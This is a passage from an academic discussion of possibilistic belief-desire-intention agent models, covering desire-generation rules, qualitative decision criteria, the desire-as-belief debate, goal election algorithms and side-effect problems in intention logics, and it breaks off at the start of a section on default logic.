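To find how strongly a rule applies, da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi take the smaller of a degree of belief and a degree of desire. This makes sense only if both degrees lie on the same scale, unlike a temperature of 20 degrees and a distance of 30 kilometres, which can't be compared. Their definition assumes that an agent can believe one thing less than it desires another, which isn't obvious.

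If a rule has no desire condition, the desire it produces is exactly as strong as the belief that triggers it. Dr. Gent desires to pay the registration to degree 1 and to present the paper to degree 0.75. His desire to pay is stronger because he trusts the programme chair more than he trusts Flaky. How much he values paying or presenting does not affect either degree. If Flaky were known for keeping his word, Dr. Gent would have a stronger desire to present his own paper.

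Adding a desire condition can only lower the result, so no conditional rule can produce a desire stronger than its triggering belief. This is somewhat plausible, since a person who doubts that a reason holds often has only a weak desire. But how much a person wants something should also depend on what is at stake.

### The fire alarm

An office worker hears the fire alarm. Tests and burnt toast have set it off before, so she finds it fully possible that there is no fire (possibility 1). She also finds a fire quite possible (0.7). Her only relevant rule is that if she believes there is a fire, she desires to leave. Her degree of belief in a fire is one minus the possibility of no fire (1 − 1 = 0), so she has no desire to leave.

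Even if she found a fire fully possible, her belief that there is one would still be 0, because it depends only on how possible it is that there is no fire. The rule also doesn't represent damage, so it makes no difference whether a fire would kill everyone in the building or scorch a waste-paper bin. If she treated the alarm as a report of fire from a source she trusts to degree 0.2, her desire to leave would have degree 0.2, and an unconditional desire of degree 0.5 to finish her coffee would outrank it.

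Expected utility theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For example, a fire might have a probability of 1 in 100, while going outside has a value of −1 for an agent and staying in a burning building has a value of −10,000.

| | Loss if there is a fire | Loss if there is no fire | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She stays | 10,000 | 0 | 100 |

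She should leave, although a fire is very unlikely. If she would lose only 50 units in a fire, the expected loss from staying would be 0.5 and she should finish her coffee. This calculation requires a probability and measured losses, which the qualitative model was meant to avoid. Can the model get the case right with less information?

### Repairs within the rule language

If the designer gives her an unconditional desire of degree 1 for safety and makes it the desire condition of the fire rule, the rule's strength is the smaller of 0 and 1, so she still has no desire to leave.

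An unconditional rule that spells out what safety means works better. Under this rule, she desires, to degree 1, not to be in the building during a fire. The worlds where she stays in a fire now have utility 0 and all others have utility 1. Every world where she leaves therefore has utility 1, so she desires to leave to degree 1. But she desires this even when nothing suggests a fire, because an unconditional rule takes no account of her beliefs. The utilities now reflect the danger, but we need something else to determine whether the risk justifies a trip down the stairs.

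The designer could also give the rule an auxiliary desire with a chosen weight as a condition, as with the robot that wanted its battery topped up to degree 0.2. This is useful for minor wants, since someone who is certain that it is raining can now desire an umbrella to degree 0.3 instead of 1. But if she believes only to degree 0.2 that there is a fire, every weight from 0.2 to 1 gives her the same desire to escape, 0.2. The designer could make escaping outrank all her everyday desires by shrinking their weights to below 0.2, but this wouldn't help if her belief in the fire were 0.

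A more practical repair is to change the rule's trigger to "the alarm is ringing". She is certain of that, so the rule gives her a desire of degree 1 to leave. Workplace fire drills teach people a similar rule. But the designer has then weighed the risk for her, and learning that today's alarm is a test wouldn't weaken her desire, just as news of jellyfish didn't weaken the swimmer's.

Finally, the rule could use the possibility of a fire instead of the belief in one. She would then desire to leave to degree 0.7. But an agent that knows nothing about a building considers fires, floods and gas leaks in it fully possible, so it would desire to leave to degree 1.

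### Possibilistic decision criteria

Researchers in possibility theory have a way of combining uncertainty and utility that handles the alarm better. Dubois and Prade, in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, introduced a cautious criterion for scoring acts, and its optimistic counterpart appears beside it in later work. Each act *f* has an outcome *f*(*s*) in each state *s* that the world might be in. The scores are:

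- pessimistic: v⁻(*f*) = the minimum over all states of max(1 − π(*s*), u(*f*(*s*)))
- optimistic: v⁺(*f*) = the maximum over all states of min(π(*s*), u(*f*(*s*)))

An act gets a high pessimistic score only if it turns out well in every fairly plausible state, but it gets a high optimistic score if it turns out well in at least one.

Suppose leaving has utility 0.8 whether or not there is a fire, staying has utility 1 if there is no fire, and staying in a fire has utility 0. With the possibility of a fire at 0.7, the scores are:

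| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves | min(max(0.3, 0.8), max(0, 0.8)) = 0.8 | max(min(0.7, 0.8), min(1, 0.8)) = 0.8 |
| She stays | min(max(0.3, 0), max(0, 1)) = 0.3 | max(min(0.7, 0), min(1, 1)) = 1 |

After the alarm, a pessimist leaves and an optimist stays. Before it, the pessimist might have given a fire a possibility of only 0.1. Staying would then have scored 0.9, so she would have stayed. The alarm changes her decision even though her degree of belief in a fire is 0 both before and after it. The stakes matter too. If staying in a fire had utility 0.9 because the fire was sure to be trivial, she would stay.

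With no information, every state has possibility 1 and the pessimistic score is the utility of the worst outcome. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed this rule for decisions under complete ignorance. She would leave any building she knew nothing about if she followed it, so a pessimist needs some prior belief that buildings aren't usually on fire.

Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, derive both criteria from axioms about which acts a person prefers, as Leonard Savage had done for expected utility. They illustrate how the criteria differ from expected utility with a lottery whose prize, a trip to the seaside, is replaced by a less attractive trip to the mountains. A person who maximises expected utility likes the new lottery less than the old one, and less than a guaranteed trip to the mountains. For a person who follows the qualitative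 criteria, the new lottery is exactly as good as the old one if winning isn't plausible enough for the change to matter, and exactly as good as the guaranteed trip if winning is plausible enough for the ticket to count as the trip itself.

The criteria don't average outcomes, so an advantage in one state can't make up for a disadvantage in another. A real improvement can also leave a score unchanged. If people who stay at their desks get free cake, the pessimistic score for staying is still 0.3, because it depends only on the possible fire.

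### For and against a common scale

Both criteria compare possibilities with utilities. The pessimist stays when 1 − π(fire) is greater than the utility of leaving, and that comparison depends on how the two scales correspond. In *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, Fargier and Perny (2013) illustrate this dependence with two states, one with possibility 1 and the other with possibility 0.5, and four outcomes ranked from best to worst. Act *f* has the best outcome in the likelier state and the worst in the other. Act *g* has the second-best outcome in the likelier state and the third-best in the other. They then assign utilities to the outcomes in two ways, both of which respect the ranking.

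| Utilities, best to worst | Pessimistic score of *f* | Pessimistic score of *g* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | *f* |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | *g* |

The decision-maker's ranking of outcomes hasn't changed, and neither has her ranking of states, but her choice has.

The same can happen with desire-generation rules. Suppose one rule has a belief of 0.5 and an auxiliary desire of 0.4, and another has a belief of 1 and an auxiliary desire of 0.3. The first rule produces the stronger desire, 0.4 against 0.3. If the auxiliary desire is instead 0.9 in the first rule and 0.8 in the second, the second rule produces the stronger desire, 0.8 against 0.5. A designer who treats the numbers only as rankings could reverse an agent's priorities without noticing.

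Dubois and colleagues call the common scale a strong assumption, but point out that classical utility theory makes it too. Preferences between acts can also give the scale some meaning. The office worker can compare a certain outcome with a bet that yields the best outcome if there is no fire and the worst if there is. If she finds them equally good, the certain outcome belongs at the same point on the scale as "no fire". The rule-based model doesn't have this support. Dr. Gent's 0.75 comes from his trust in Flaky, and nobody has asked him which certain outcome he would find as good as a bet on Flaky's absence.

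The main argument for a common scale is that the alternatives do worse. Fargier and Perny study rules that use only the two rankings. Such a rule prefers one act to another if the states where it does at least as well are together more plausible than the states where the other act does at least as well. With three equally probable states, this can go round in a circle, as in the voting paradox:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
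|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | best | middle | worst |
| *g* | middle | worst | best |
| *h* | worst | best | middle |

Each act beats the next in two states out of three, and *h* beats *f*. Fargier and Perny prove that, under mild conditions, a purely qualitative rule whose strict preferences are transitive must have a group of states that outweighs all the others. If an act is better in every state of that group, the decision-maker prefers it, whatever happens in the other states. If it is better in some states of the group and worse in others, she has no strict preference.

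In the fire case, "no fire" is the more plausible state, and staying is better if there is no fire, so she stays, however terrible a fire would be. If she found a fire exactly as plausible as no fire, she would have no preference between leaving and staying. These results support the remark by Dubois and colleagues that methods without a common scale are either indecisive or very risky. Boutilier nevertheless keeps the scales separate, because users tell an agent the order within each ranking but not how the two rankings compare.

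The common scale is probably not the problem with the rule-based model, because the pessimistic criterion needs the same assumption and still has the worker leave the building. The pessimistic criterion keeps possibility and utility separate until she compares acts, whereas the rule-based model combines belief and desire earlier, when it computes the utilities. The worlds in which Dr. Gent presents and nobody has paid the fee have utility 0.75 because he has some doubt about Flaky, not because he would be only three-quarters satisfied with them. An agent that then scored its options with the pessimistic criterion could therefore count the same doubt twice. The rule-based model also has no separate category for acts. "She leaves" and "there is a fire" are both basic propositions, and nothing marks the first as up to her.

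### Can a belief produce a desire by itself?

Dr. Gent's rule for paying the fee has only one condition, a belief, so a belief seems to be enough to give him a desire. Many philosophers deny that this is possible. David Hume held that beliefs and desires are separate states and that neither requires the other. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) describes and criticises the modern version of this view, in which beliefs are meant to fit the world and desires are meant to make the world fit them. The paper cites Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If a list doesn't match the basket when it should, the mistake is in what the shopper bought if the list is his, and in what the detective wrote if it is the detective's.

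Anti-Humeans reply that some beliefs do require desires, at least in a rational person. If Dr. Gent believes that it would be good to present the paper, he ought to want to. David Lewis turned this into a precise thesis in 1988, and argued in that year and again in 1996 that it conflicts with standard decision theory. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate his argument in a few lines. Let *A* be a proposition, *G* the proposition that *A* is good, P the agent's probabilities and V its degrees of desire, with the subscript *A* marking their values after it learns *A*. Lewis considers two requirements:

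- Desire as belief: V(*A*) = P(*G*). The agent desires *A* exactly as much as it believes *A* to be good.
- Invariance: V_A(*A*) = V(*A*). Learning that *A* is true doesn't change how much the agent desires it.

If the first holds both before and after the agent learns *A*, then

P(*G*) = V(*A*) = V_A(*A*) = P_A(*G*) = P(*G* | *A*)

So whether *A* is good must be probabilistically independent of whether *A* is true. But ordinary learning can destroy this independence. Let *A* be "Dr. Gent presents the paper", and suppose he gives each of the four combinations of *A* and *G* a probability of 1/4. P(*G*) and P(*G* | *A*) are then both 1/2. Now he learns that at least one of *A* and *G* is true. This rules out one combination and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. P(*G*) has risen to 2/3, while P(*G* | *A*) is still 1/2, so he can no longer satisfy both requirements.

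Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, accept Lewis's mathematics but question his assumption that *G* is the same proposition throughout. If "good" means something like "I approve of it", what a sentence calling something good expresses depends on the speaker's state of mind. The proposition that Dr. Gent has to believe may then change as his beliefs and desires do, and the proof no longer works. They argue that the same holds for theories on which the right act is the one that does most good by the agent's own expectations. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, since for almost any degree of desire one can find *some* proposition that the agent believes to that degree, and that proposition need not be about goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established ethical theories do specify the proposition. One drawback is that two people who disagree about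 whether something is good may only be reporting different attitudes. Hájek and Pettit think such people can still argue usefully if both assume that their minds work alike, because a difference in attitude then suggests that one of them has made a mistake.

Bradley and List keep the meaning of "good" fixed and separate facts from values. The probability of a world is the probability of its factual part multiplied by the probability of its evaluative part. Learning a pure fact never changes a belief about what is good, so the independence remains. The news that violated the independence, "*A* or *G*", mixes facts and values. Bradley and List think Invariance is no longer plausible when facts and values are correlated. They imagine an athlete who is poor at sprinting and good at the high jump. She would prefer a standard of athletic excellence that favours jumping, but if she learned that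 she was going to sprint well, she might prefer one that favours sprinting.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) goes further and argues that Invariance contradicts the decision theory in which Lewis worked. Richard Jeffrey's theory measures the desirability of a proposition by how welcome the news of it would be. As an agent becomes certain of something, it stops being news, and its desirability approaches that of a tautology. The paper still rejects the simple thesis, because a single belief that something is good doesn't distinguish slightly good things from excellent ones. It instead defends the thesis of Broome's *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness, provided that the content of value propositions can vary. Nissan-Rozen's *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* (2015) proves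 that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions hold together only in trivial cases.

Desire-as-belief would not refute Hume even if it were true. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* cites Michael Smith, who defends the Humean view but allows that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to go together. The belief and the desire would still be separate states, and an irrational person could have one without the other.

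### Why Lewis's result doesn't settle the matter here

If no other rule concerns paying, J(*r*) = B(*a*), so Dr. Gent desires to pay the fee exactly as much as he believes that the paper is accepted. This resembles desire-as-belief, with "the paper is accepted" in place of "paying is good", but J takes the worst case, whereas desirability in Lewis's framework is an average over the ways a proposition could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If Dr. Gent changes his mind about which of the worlds where he pays is most likely, J(*r*) changes only if his belief in acceptance changes too.

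The rule-based model's lack of averages isn't a complete defence, because according to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, John Collins showed in 1988 that a qualitative version of desire-as-belief conflicts with plausible constraints on belief revision. The model's stronger defence is that it doesn't impose Invariance. Suppose Dr. Gent hasn't heard from the chair, but is certain that the organisers accept fees only for accepted papers. His belief that his paper has been accepted is 0, and so is his desire to pay. His secretary, whom he trusts completely, then tells him that the fee has been paid. He concludes that the paper has been accepted, and his desire that the fee be paid rises from 0 to 1. Learning that something is true has made him desire it, which Invariance forbids, yet his reaction is sensible.

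The model also includes no general claim about goodness. A colleague with the same beliefs and no such rule would not be irrational for not wanting to pay. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi therefore don't have to accept the anti-Humean view that some beliefs require a desire in every rational agent.

### Is a rule a standing conditional desire?

A Humean can say that Dr. Gent's belief produced his desire to pay only in combination with a desire he already had, to pay if the paper was accepted. The rule represents this standing desire, and he learned from the chair's message only that the condition had been met. This explains why his colleague, who has the same beliefs, feels no urge to pay. It also fits the fact that evidence changes an agent's beliefs but never its rules.

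The formal details fit less well. Before the chair writes, every world has utility 0, so the supposed standing desire doesn't make a world where he pays for an accepted paper any better than one where he doesn't. A conditional preference in Boutilier's logic ranks those worlds from the start. Even once the paper is accepted, "ideally he pays, given acceptance" implies "ideally he pays" only if acceptance is itself ideal. A desire-generation rule, by contrast, turns the belief in acceptance into an unconditional desire to pay.

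A standing desire would also have its own strength. Most people want very strongly to get out if there is a fire, and they want this just as strongly on days when they are sure there isn't one. A desire-generation rule has no such strength, and the desire it generates gets its strength from the belief. The rule is therefore closer to a disposition to acquire a desire than to a desire the agent already has, and an anti-Humean could accept it as easily as a Humean.

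Rewriting the rules as real conditional desires would favour the Humean and would also help with the alarm example. The office worker would have a desire of degree 1 to be outside, given a fire. This would give staying in a fire a very low utility without constraining the utility of worlds where there is no fire. Her beliefs about the alarm would affect how much weight she should give that outcome when deciding whether to leave, but not how bad it would be.

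## Choosing goals from desires

Deliberation leaves Dr. Gent with more desires than he can act on. Some are impossible or incompatible with each other, so he has to choose which to pursue before he can use a planner. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi call this step goal election.

### Consistent with each other and with the facts

The traveller wants to go to Athens (*a*) and to keep her savings (*s*). The set {*a*, *s*} is logically consistent, because both are true in one of her four worlds. But she is certain that the trip will use up her savings, so that world has possibility 0. If she adopted both as goals, her planner would search for a way to achieve both, which she firmly believes is impossible.

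Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi therefore test a set of desires against the agent's beliefs. In their 2010 paper, the possibility of a set S is the value of the most possible world in which *every* member of S is true:

Π(S) = the largest π(ω) among worlds ω where all of S holds

A set S is consistent relative to the agent's beliefs if Π(S) is above 0. A logically inconsistent set always fails this test, because no world makes all its members true. The test has to be applied to the set as a whole. If the traveller has two weeks of leave and wants to make three week-long trips, any two fit but all three don't.

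The test is also easy to pass. If she were sure only to degree 0.99 that the trip would use up her savings, {*a*, *s*} would have possibility 0.01 and would count as consistent. Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues found that an earlier definition of coherence between beliefs and intentions was also too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one in *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions*.

The idea behind the test comes from the philosophy of intention. Bratman (1984) argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that people form intentions largely to coordinate what they do over time, so a person should be able to carry out all her intentions together if her beliefs are true. Bratman may want to play basketball and finish his paper today even though he knows he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

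One of Bratman's examples shows that the standard can be too strict for things a person merely tries to do. A player guides missiles in two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. Each target is hard to hit, so aiming at both is a sensible way to improve his chances of hitting one. Bratman concludes that a person can try to do something, and even do it intentionally, without intending it. The possibilistic test rules out the pair of goals "hit target 1" and "hit target 2", but it allows the single goal "hit target 1 or target 2", which describes the player's aim quite well.

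### Possibility first, desire second

Many sets of desires pass the test, so the agent needs a way to choose among them. In the 2010 definition, it does the following:

1. Consider every set of formulas that it desires to a degree above 0.
2. For a threshold γ, keep the sets with Π(S) ≥ γ.
3. Among these, choose the set with the highest degree of desire J(S), which is the utility of the worst world where all of S holds.
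4. Use the highest γ for which step 2 leaves any sets at all. This value is called γ*.

γ* turns out to be the possibility of the most possible world that has any utility, because a formula that describes only that world is itself something the agent desires. It is therefore 1 unless the agent's beliefs count against every world it likes.

The worlds in which Dr. Gent pays the registration fee have the highest utility, 1, and some of them are fully possible, so γ* = 1 and the elected goal is *r*, to pay the fee. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi comment that he must certainly pay, but that planning the trip is less urgent because Flaky may still change his mind.

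They describe agents that elect goals this way as pragmatic and risk-averse, because the agent may choose the desires that are most possible over those with the highest utility. But the rule puts possibility first no matter how small the difference in possibility is. Suppose the traveller desires a postcard from Athens to degree 0.1 and a trip there to degree 1. Nothing she knows counts against the postcard, so its possibility is 1. If a faint rumour of a strike lowers the possibility of the trip to 0.9, she gives up the trip as a goal and settles for the postcard. If she instead rated each desire by the smaller of its possibility and its degree, the trip would score 0.9 and the postcard 0.1. That rule needs a common scale for belief and desire, which the model already assumes.

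Full possibility is also only weak evidence that a desire is likely to be fulfilled. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi explained in 2014 that the agent should first consider only desires whose fulfilment would be normal, unsurprising or likely. But a desire can be fully possible just because the agent has heard nothing about its chances, so the rule favours desires that the agent knows little about. Dr. Gent finds a hotel room possible only to degree 0.8 because of the rumour, whereas he would find a prize for the best paper fully possible if nobody had ever mentioned one to him.

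### Why presenting the paper is not a goal

Flaky's unreliability only partly explains why Dr. Gent doesn't choose presenting the paper as a goal. It makes his desire to present weaker than his desire to pay, but the two are compatible (the set {*r*, *p*} is fully possible), so he could adopt both.

Under the 2010 definition, {*r*, *p*} is also exactly as desirable as {*r*}. Every world in which he pays has utility 1, including those in which he also presents, so both sets have degree 1. The definition therefore gives Dr. Gent no reason either to include presenting or to leave it out. It would equally allow the goal of paying and *not* presenting.

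The 2010 algorithm breaks such ties by choosing the least specific formula with the required utility, which is why it leaves out presenting. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi reason that a less specific desire is at least as likely to be possible, so once the algorithm has found one with the highest utility, looking for more specific ones would waste time.

Under the 2014 definition, which gives a set the degree of its weakest member, {*r*, *p*} has degree 0.75 and ranks below {*r*}. The result is the same as in 2010, but now the definition itself excludes every desire weaker than the best one available. A traveller who desires a trip with degree 1 and watered plants with degree 0.99 chooses only the trip, although asking a neighbour to water the plants would not interfere with it.

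The agent cannot avoid this by pursuing its goals one after another, with Dr. Gent first paying the fee and then thinking about the trip, because the model has no way to mark a goal as achieved. After he pays and becomes certain that the fee is paid, he still believes that the paper is accepted, so his rule still generates the desire to pay. The worlds in which the fee is paid still have utility 1 and are still fully possible, so he elects paying again every time he repeats the election.

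A designer could change the rule so that the agent desires to pay only if he believes that the paper is accepted *and* the fee is unpaid. After paying, he would lose that desire, and the trip would become his strongest remaining concern. The change works only if he believes beforehand that the fee is unpaid.

The 2010 algorithm has a different problem when desires are equally strong. Suppose Dr. Gent becomes certain that Flaky is unavailable. His desires to present and to have a ticket and a room then rise to degree 1, the same as his desire to pay. The least specific formula that guarantees utility 1 is now *r* ∨ *p* ∨ (*t* ∧ *h*), so his goal is to pay *or* to present *or* to have a ticket and a room. This goal is easier to achieve than his previous one, even though he is now surer that he has to go, because he could book a flight and a hotel without ever paying the conference fee.

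The 2014 algorithm returns all three desires as separate goals, which is much closer to what he needs. But this means the two algorithms are not equivalent, although da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi present a proof that they are.

### How the two algorithms differ

Both algorithms start with γ = 1 and with δ, the required degree of desire, at its highest value.

The 2010 algorithm forms the disjunction of all worlds with utility δ or more. If the possibility of this disjunction is at least γ, the algorithm returns it as the only goal. Otherwise it lowers δ to the next value and tries again. If δ reaches 0, it lowers γ and starts again from the highest δ.

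The 2014 algorithm works on the desire base without listing worlds. It takes all the desires in the base of degree δ or more. If *at least one* of them has possibility γ or more, it returns *all* of them. Otherwise it lowers δ, and then γ, in the same way.

The traveller has two unconditional rules, which give degree 0.1 to the postcard (*x*) and degree 1 to the trip (*y*). Her only belief is ¬*y*, which she holds to degree 0.1.

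| World | Possibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| postcard and trip | 0.9 | 1 |
| trip only | 0.9 | 1 |
| postcard only | 1 | 0.1 |
| neither | 1 | 0 |

At γ = 1, any elected set must be true in one of the two fully possible worlds, and the better of these has utility 0.1. The set {*x*} has possibility 1 and degree 0.1, so the 2010 and 2014 definitions both allow it, but neither allows a set that includes *y*.

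The 2010 algorithm first tries δ = 1. The worlds with utility 1 are those where *y* is true, and their possibility is only 0.9, so the algorithm moves on to δ = 0.1. Three worlds have at least this utility. Together they make up *x* ∨ *y*, which is fully possible, so the algorithm returns "postcard or trip". This answer is valid under the 2010 definition because it has the same possibility and degree as {*x*}.

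The 2014 algorithm also rejects the trip, *y*, at δ = 1. At δ = 0.1, its list contains both *x* and *y*, and it returns {*x*, *y*} because the postcard, *x*, is fully possible. The trip is now included only because the postcard passes the test.

The office-or-beach test produces a more serious discrepancy. An agent desires to degree 1 to spend the day at the office, and to degree 1 to spend it at the beach, and is certain that it can't do both. The calculations from the published definitions and algorithms come out as follows:

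| | Postcard and trip | Office and beach |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 definition | allows {postcard} and {postcard or trip} | allows {office}, {beach} and {office or beach} |
| 2010 algorithm | postcard or trip | office or beach |
| 2014 definition | allows {postcard} and {postcard or trip} | allows these three and {office, beach} |
| 2014 algorithm | postcard, trip | office, beach |

(The definitions also allow some more specific goals, such as "office and not beach".)

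In the office case, the 2014 definition is flawed as well as the algorithm. The definition requires each desire to be possible on its own, but doesn't require that the agent can fulfil them together. It even allows the set of "office and not beach" and "beach and not office", which logically contradict each other.

If the agent desires the beach only to degree 0.9, both algorithms return the office alone, so the problem arises only when desires are equally strong. But such ties are common in the model, because any rule that depends only on beliefs the agent is certain of produces a desire of degree 1.

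"Office or beach" is a reasonable goal to give a planner, which can then choose whichever is easier to reach. But the 2010 algorithm joins equal desires with "or" even when they don't compete, so Dr. Gent could satisfy the resulting goal without paying. The 2014 algorithm always has the agent pursue all of them, which works for Dr. Gent but cannot work for an agent who wants to be in two places at once.

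### Where the proof goes wrong

The 2014 proof of equivalence begins with the formula φ that the 2010 algorithm builds from worlds. It correctly replaces φ with the disjunction of all listed desires of degree δ or more. The next step is to return the whole list of these desires instead of {φ}, a change described as "equivalent, but more intuitive". This step fails because an agent achieves a disjunction when at least one part is true, but achieves a set of goals only when every member is true.

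The rest of the calculation is right, but it concerns the disjunction. The agent disbelieves a disjunction only as strongly as it disbelieves the most possible part:

B(¬φ) = the smallest B(¬ψ) among the listed desires ψ

The algorithm therefore checks whether the agent can have at least one of the desires, and then tells it to pursue all of them.

One repair is to return only the desires on the list that are individually possible enough. For the traveller, this returns {*x*}, as the 2014 definition requires. But it still returns both the office and the beach, because each is possible on its own.

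To avoid that, the program could add desires from strongest to weakest, including each one only if the whole set would remain possible to degree γ*. Dr. Gent would then elect both paying and presenting, which the 2010 definition allows. He would still leave out the ticket and room, because the rumour lowers the possibility of having both to 0.8. With the office and the beach, the program would elect whichever came first in the list. A priority between the two rules would be a better basis for the order, but the possibilistic model has no such priorities.

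According to Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, the 2014 algorithm needs on the order of *m*²*n* entailment checks, where *m* is the number of formulas in the belief base and *n* the number in the desire base. The algorithm tries at most about *m* values of γ and, for each, at most *n* values of δ. Finding how strongly the agent believes the negation of a desire takes up to *m* checks. The total is of order *m*²*n* as long as the program examines each desire only once for each value of γ.

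These degrees of belief don't depend on γ, so a program could calculate each one once and store it. It would then need only about *m* × *n* checks, which is 2,000 instead of 200,000 for an agent with 100 beliefs and 20 desires. Once γ* was known, testing each desire together with those already elected would also take about *m* × *n* checks, so a fast algorithm could avoid the wrong answers.

### What an agent's beliefs require of its goals

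In his 1987 book, Bratman made two claims about intention, which he called the asymmetry thesis. It is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one won't do it, but it can be rational to intend to do something without believing that one will. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi follow Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff in applying both claims to goals. They add two results about beliefs that an agent should be able to hold without acquiring a corresponding goal.

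An agent can't choose a goal that it believes too strongly to be false. If φ belongs to the elected set G*, then B(¬φ) ≤ 1 − γ*. This is because G* has possibility at least γ*, so all its members, including φ, are true in some world with at least that possibility. Hence Π(φ) ≥ γ*, and B(¬φ) = 1 − Π(φ) ≤ 1 − γ*.

This is only a bound. When γ* = 1, the agent has no belief against its goals. But a castaway might desire only to be rescued, and believe to degree 0.8 that no rescue will come. Then γ* = 0.2, and he still elects rescue. By Bratman's standard he couldn't rationally *intend* to be rescued, but it seems sensible to have rescue as a goal and keep a signal fire burning. The result does exclude any goal that the agent is certain won't come true.

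The 2014 algorithm can violate even this weaker guarantee. Suppose an agent desires the office and the beach to degree 1 and is certain that the beach is closed. The office is fully possible, so the algorithm returns both with γ* = 1. The bound then requires the agent's belief that it won't get to the beach to have degree 0, but that belief has degree 1. Similarly, if Dr. Gent were certain both that Flaky was unavailable and that every hotel was full, he would adopt the goal of having a ticket and a room while certain that no room was available.

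**The possibilistic model doesn't require an agent to believe that it will achieve its goal.** Dr. Gent elects paying the fee as a goal, although nothing in his belief base implies that the fee will be paid, so B(*r*) = 0. Bratman's video-game player likewise aims at a target while doubting that he will hit it. By contrast, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017), in their teaching slides on practical reasoning, include the condition that an agent that intends something believes it will succeed under normal circumstances.

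**A foreseen side effect need not become a goal.** A patient who wants a tooth fixed and is certain that this will hurt shouldn't thereby acquire the goal of being in pain. Wooldridge and colleagues call this difficulty the side-effect problem or the package deal problem. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi use this patient to prove their result. Her only rule gives degree 1 to having the tooth fixed, so all worlds with a fixed tooth have utility 1 and all others have utility 0. The algorithm chooses "tooth fixed" as her goal. Pain is not a desire, because the worst world with pain, in which she suffers and the tooth is still bad, has utility 0.

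**A belief need not become a goal.** A model has the transference problem if it forces agents to adopt their beliefs as goals. For example, an agent certain that the sun will rise tomorrow would have to make the sunrise a goal. One formula that the agent believes but doesn't desire is enough to prove that the possibilistic model avoids this problem. Dr. Gent is certain that his paper is accepted, but he desires acceptance to degree 0, because he gets nothing from it if he neither pays nor presents nor has a ticket and a room. He can still have a goal that he believes is already achieved, such as paying the fee.

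### How earlier logics handled the dentist

The last two results address problems that arose in logics of intention around 1990. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) set out to show how an agent can avoid intending everything it foresees. In their logic, an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds compatible with its beliefs, and has as a goal whatever is true in all the worlds it has chosen. The chosen worlds must be among those compatible with its beliefs. This keeps goals realistic, but it also makes every belief a goal, since anything true in all the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs is also true in the ones it chooses. If the patient believes that treatment always hurts, it hurts in every world she can choose where she has it.

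Cohen and Levesque avoid the unwanted conclusion by treating intentions as *persistent* goals, which an agent gives up only under certain conditions. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that the patient is still committed to the pain if she will always believe that treatment hurts.

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, a world is a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. For every world compatible with the agent's beliefs, there must be a goal world that is the same tree with some branches cut away. The agent therefore believes that its goals are achievable. But there may also be goal worlds that correspond to no world compatible with its beliefs, and in one of these the patient could have the tooth filled without pain. Pain is then not one of her goals, because a goal must be true in all her goal worlds.

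In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) say that Cohen and Levesque's logic captures some aspects of the asymmetry thesis faithfully but doesn't solve every side-effect problem. They say their own earlier logic solves all the side-effect problems but captures only a weak form of the thesis, and they combine ideas from both logics.

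In Rao and Georgeff's logic, pain isn't one of the patient's goals because one of her goal worlds has no pain. The possibilistic model also gives utilities to worlds that she believes impossible, including those with painless treatment, but it rules out pain as a goal because pain without treatment is worth nothing to her, not because of these worlds.

The two also treat logical truths and consequences differently. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their agent has every logical truth as a goal. If it has φ and "if φ then ψ" as goals, it must also have ψ as a goal. A possibilistic agent usually doesn't desire logical truths at all, and its goal of having a ticket and a room doesn't imply the goal of having a ticket.

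An agent that doesn't adopt a side effect as a goal should still take it into account. Rao and Georgeff's patient can use her belief about the pain when deciding whether to bring a strong painkiller. In the possibilistic model, she needs a rule that gives her a desire to be free of pain. Suppose this desire has degree 0.9 and the desire for treatment has degree 1. Both algorithms make treatment her goal. If the degrees are swapped, both make freedom from pain her goal, and she stays away from the dentist. If both desires have degree 1, the 2010 algorithm gives her the goal of having the tooth fixed or being free of pain, which she can achieve by staying at home. The 2014 algorithm gives her the goal of achieving both, although she is certain that she can't.

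## Conflicting desires: priorities, defeasible rules and arguments

The possibilistic model can only use degrees to choose between desires, so it gives bad advice to the patient who wants treatment and freedom from pain equally. Another line of work leaves out the degrees and looks at conflicts between the rules themselves. When two rules lead to incompatible conclusions, the system has to determine which of them the agent may follow.

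### Default rules and extensions

Much of this work builds on default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980. A default rule *A* ↪ *C* lets an agent that accepts *A* conclude *C*, unless something else it accepts contradicts *C*. If the agent knows only that Tweety is a bird, the default "birds fly" lets it conclude that he flies. If it also knows that Tweety has a broken wing and can't fly, it keeps the rule but can't apply it to him.

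Whether a rule applies depends on the agent's other conclusions, including some it hasn't reached yet. Default logic deals with this by guessing and checking:

1. Guess the complete set of conclusions, E.
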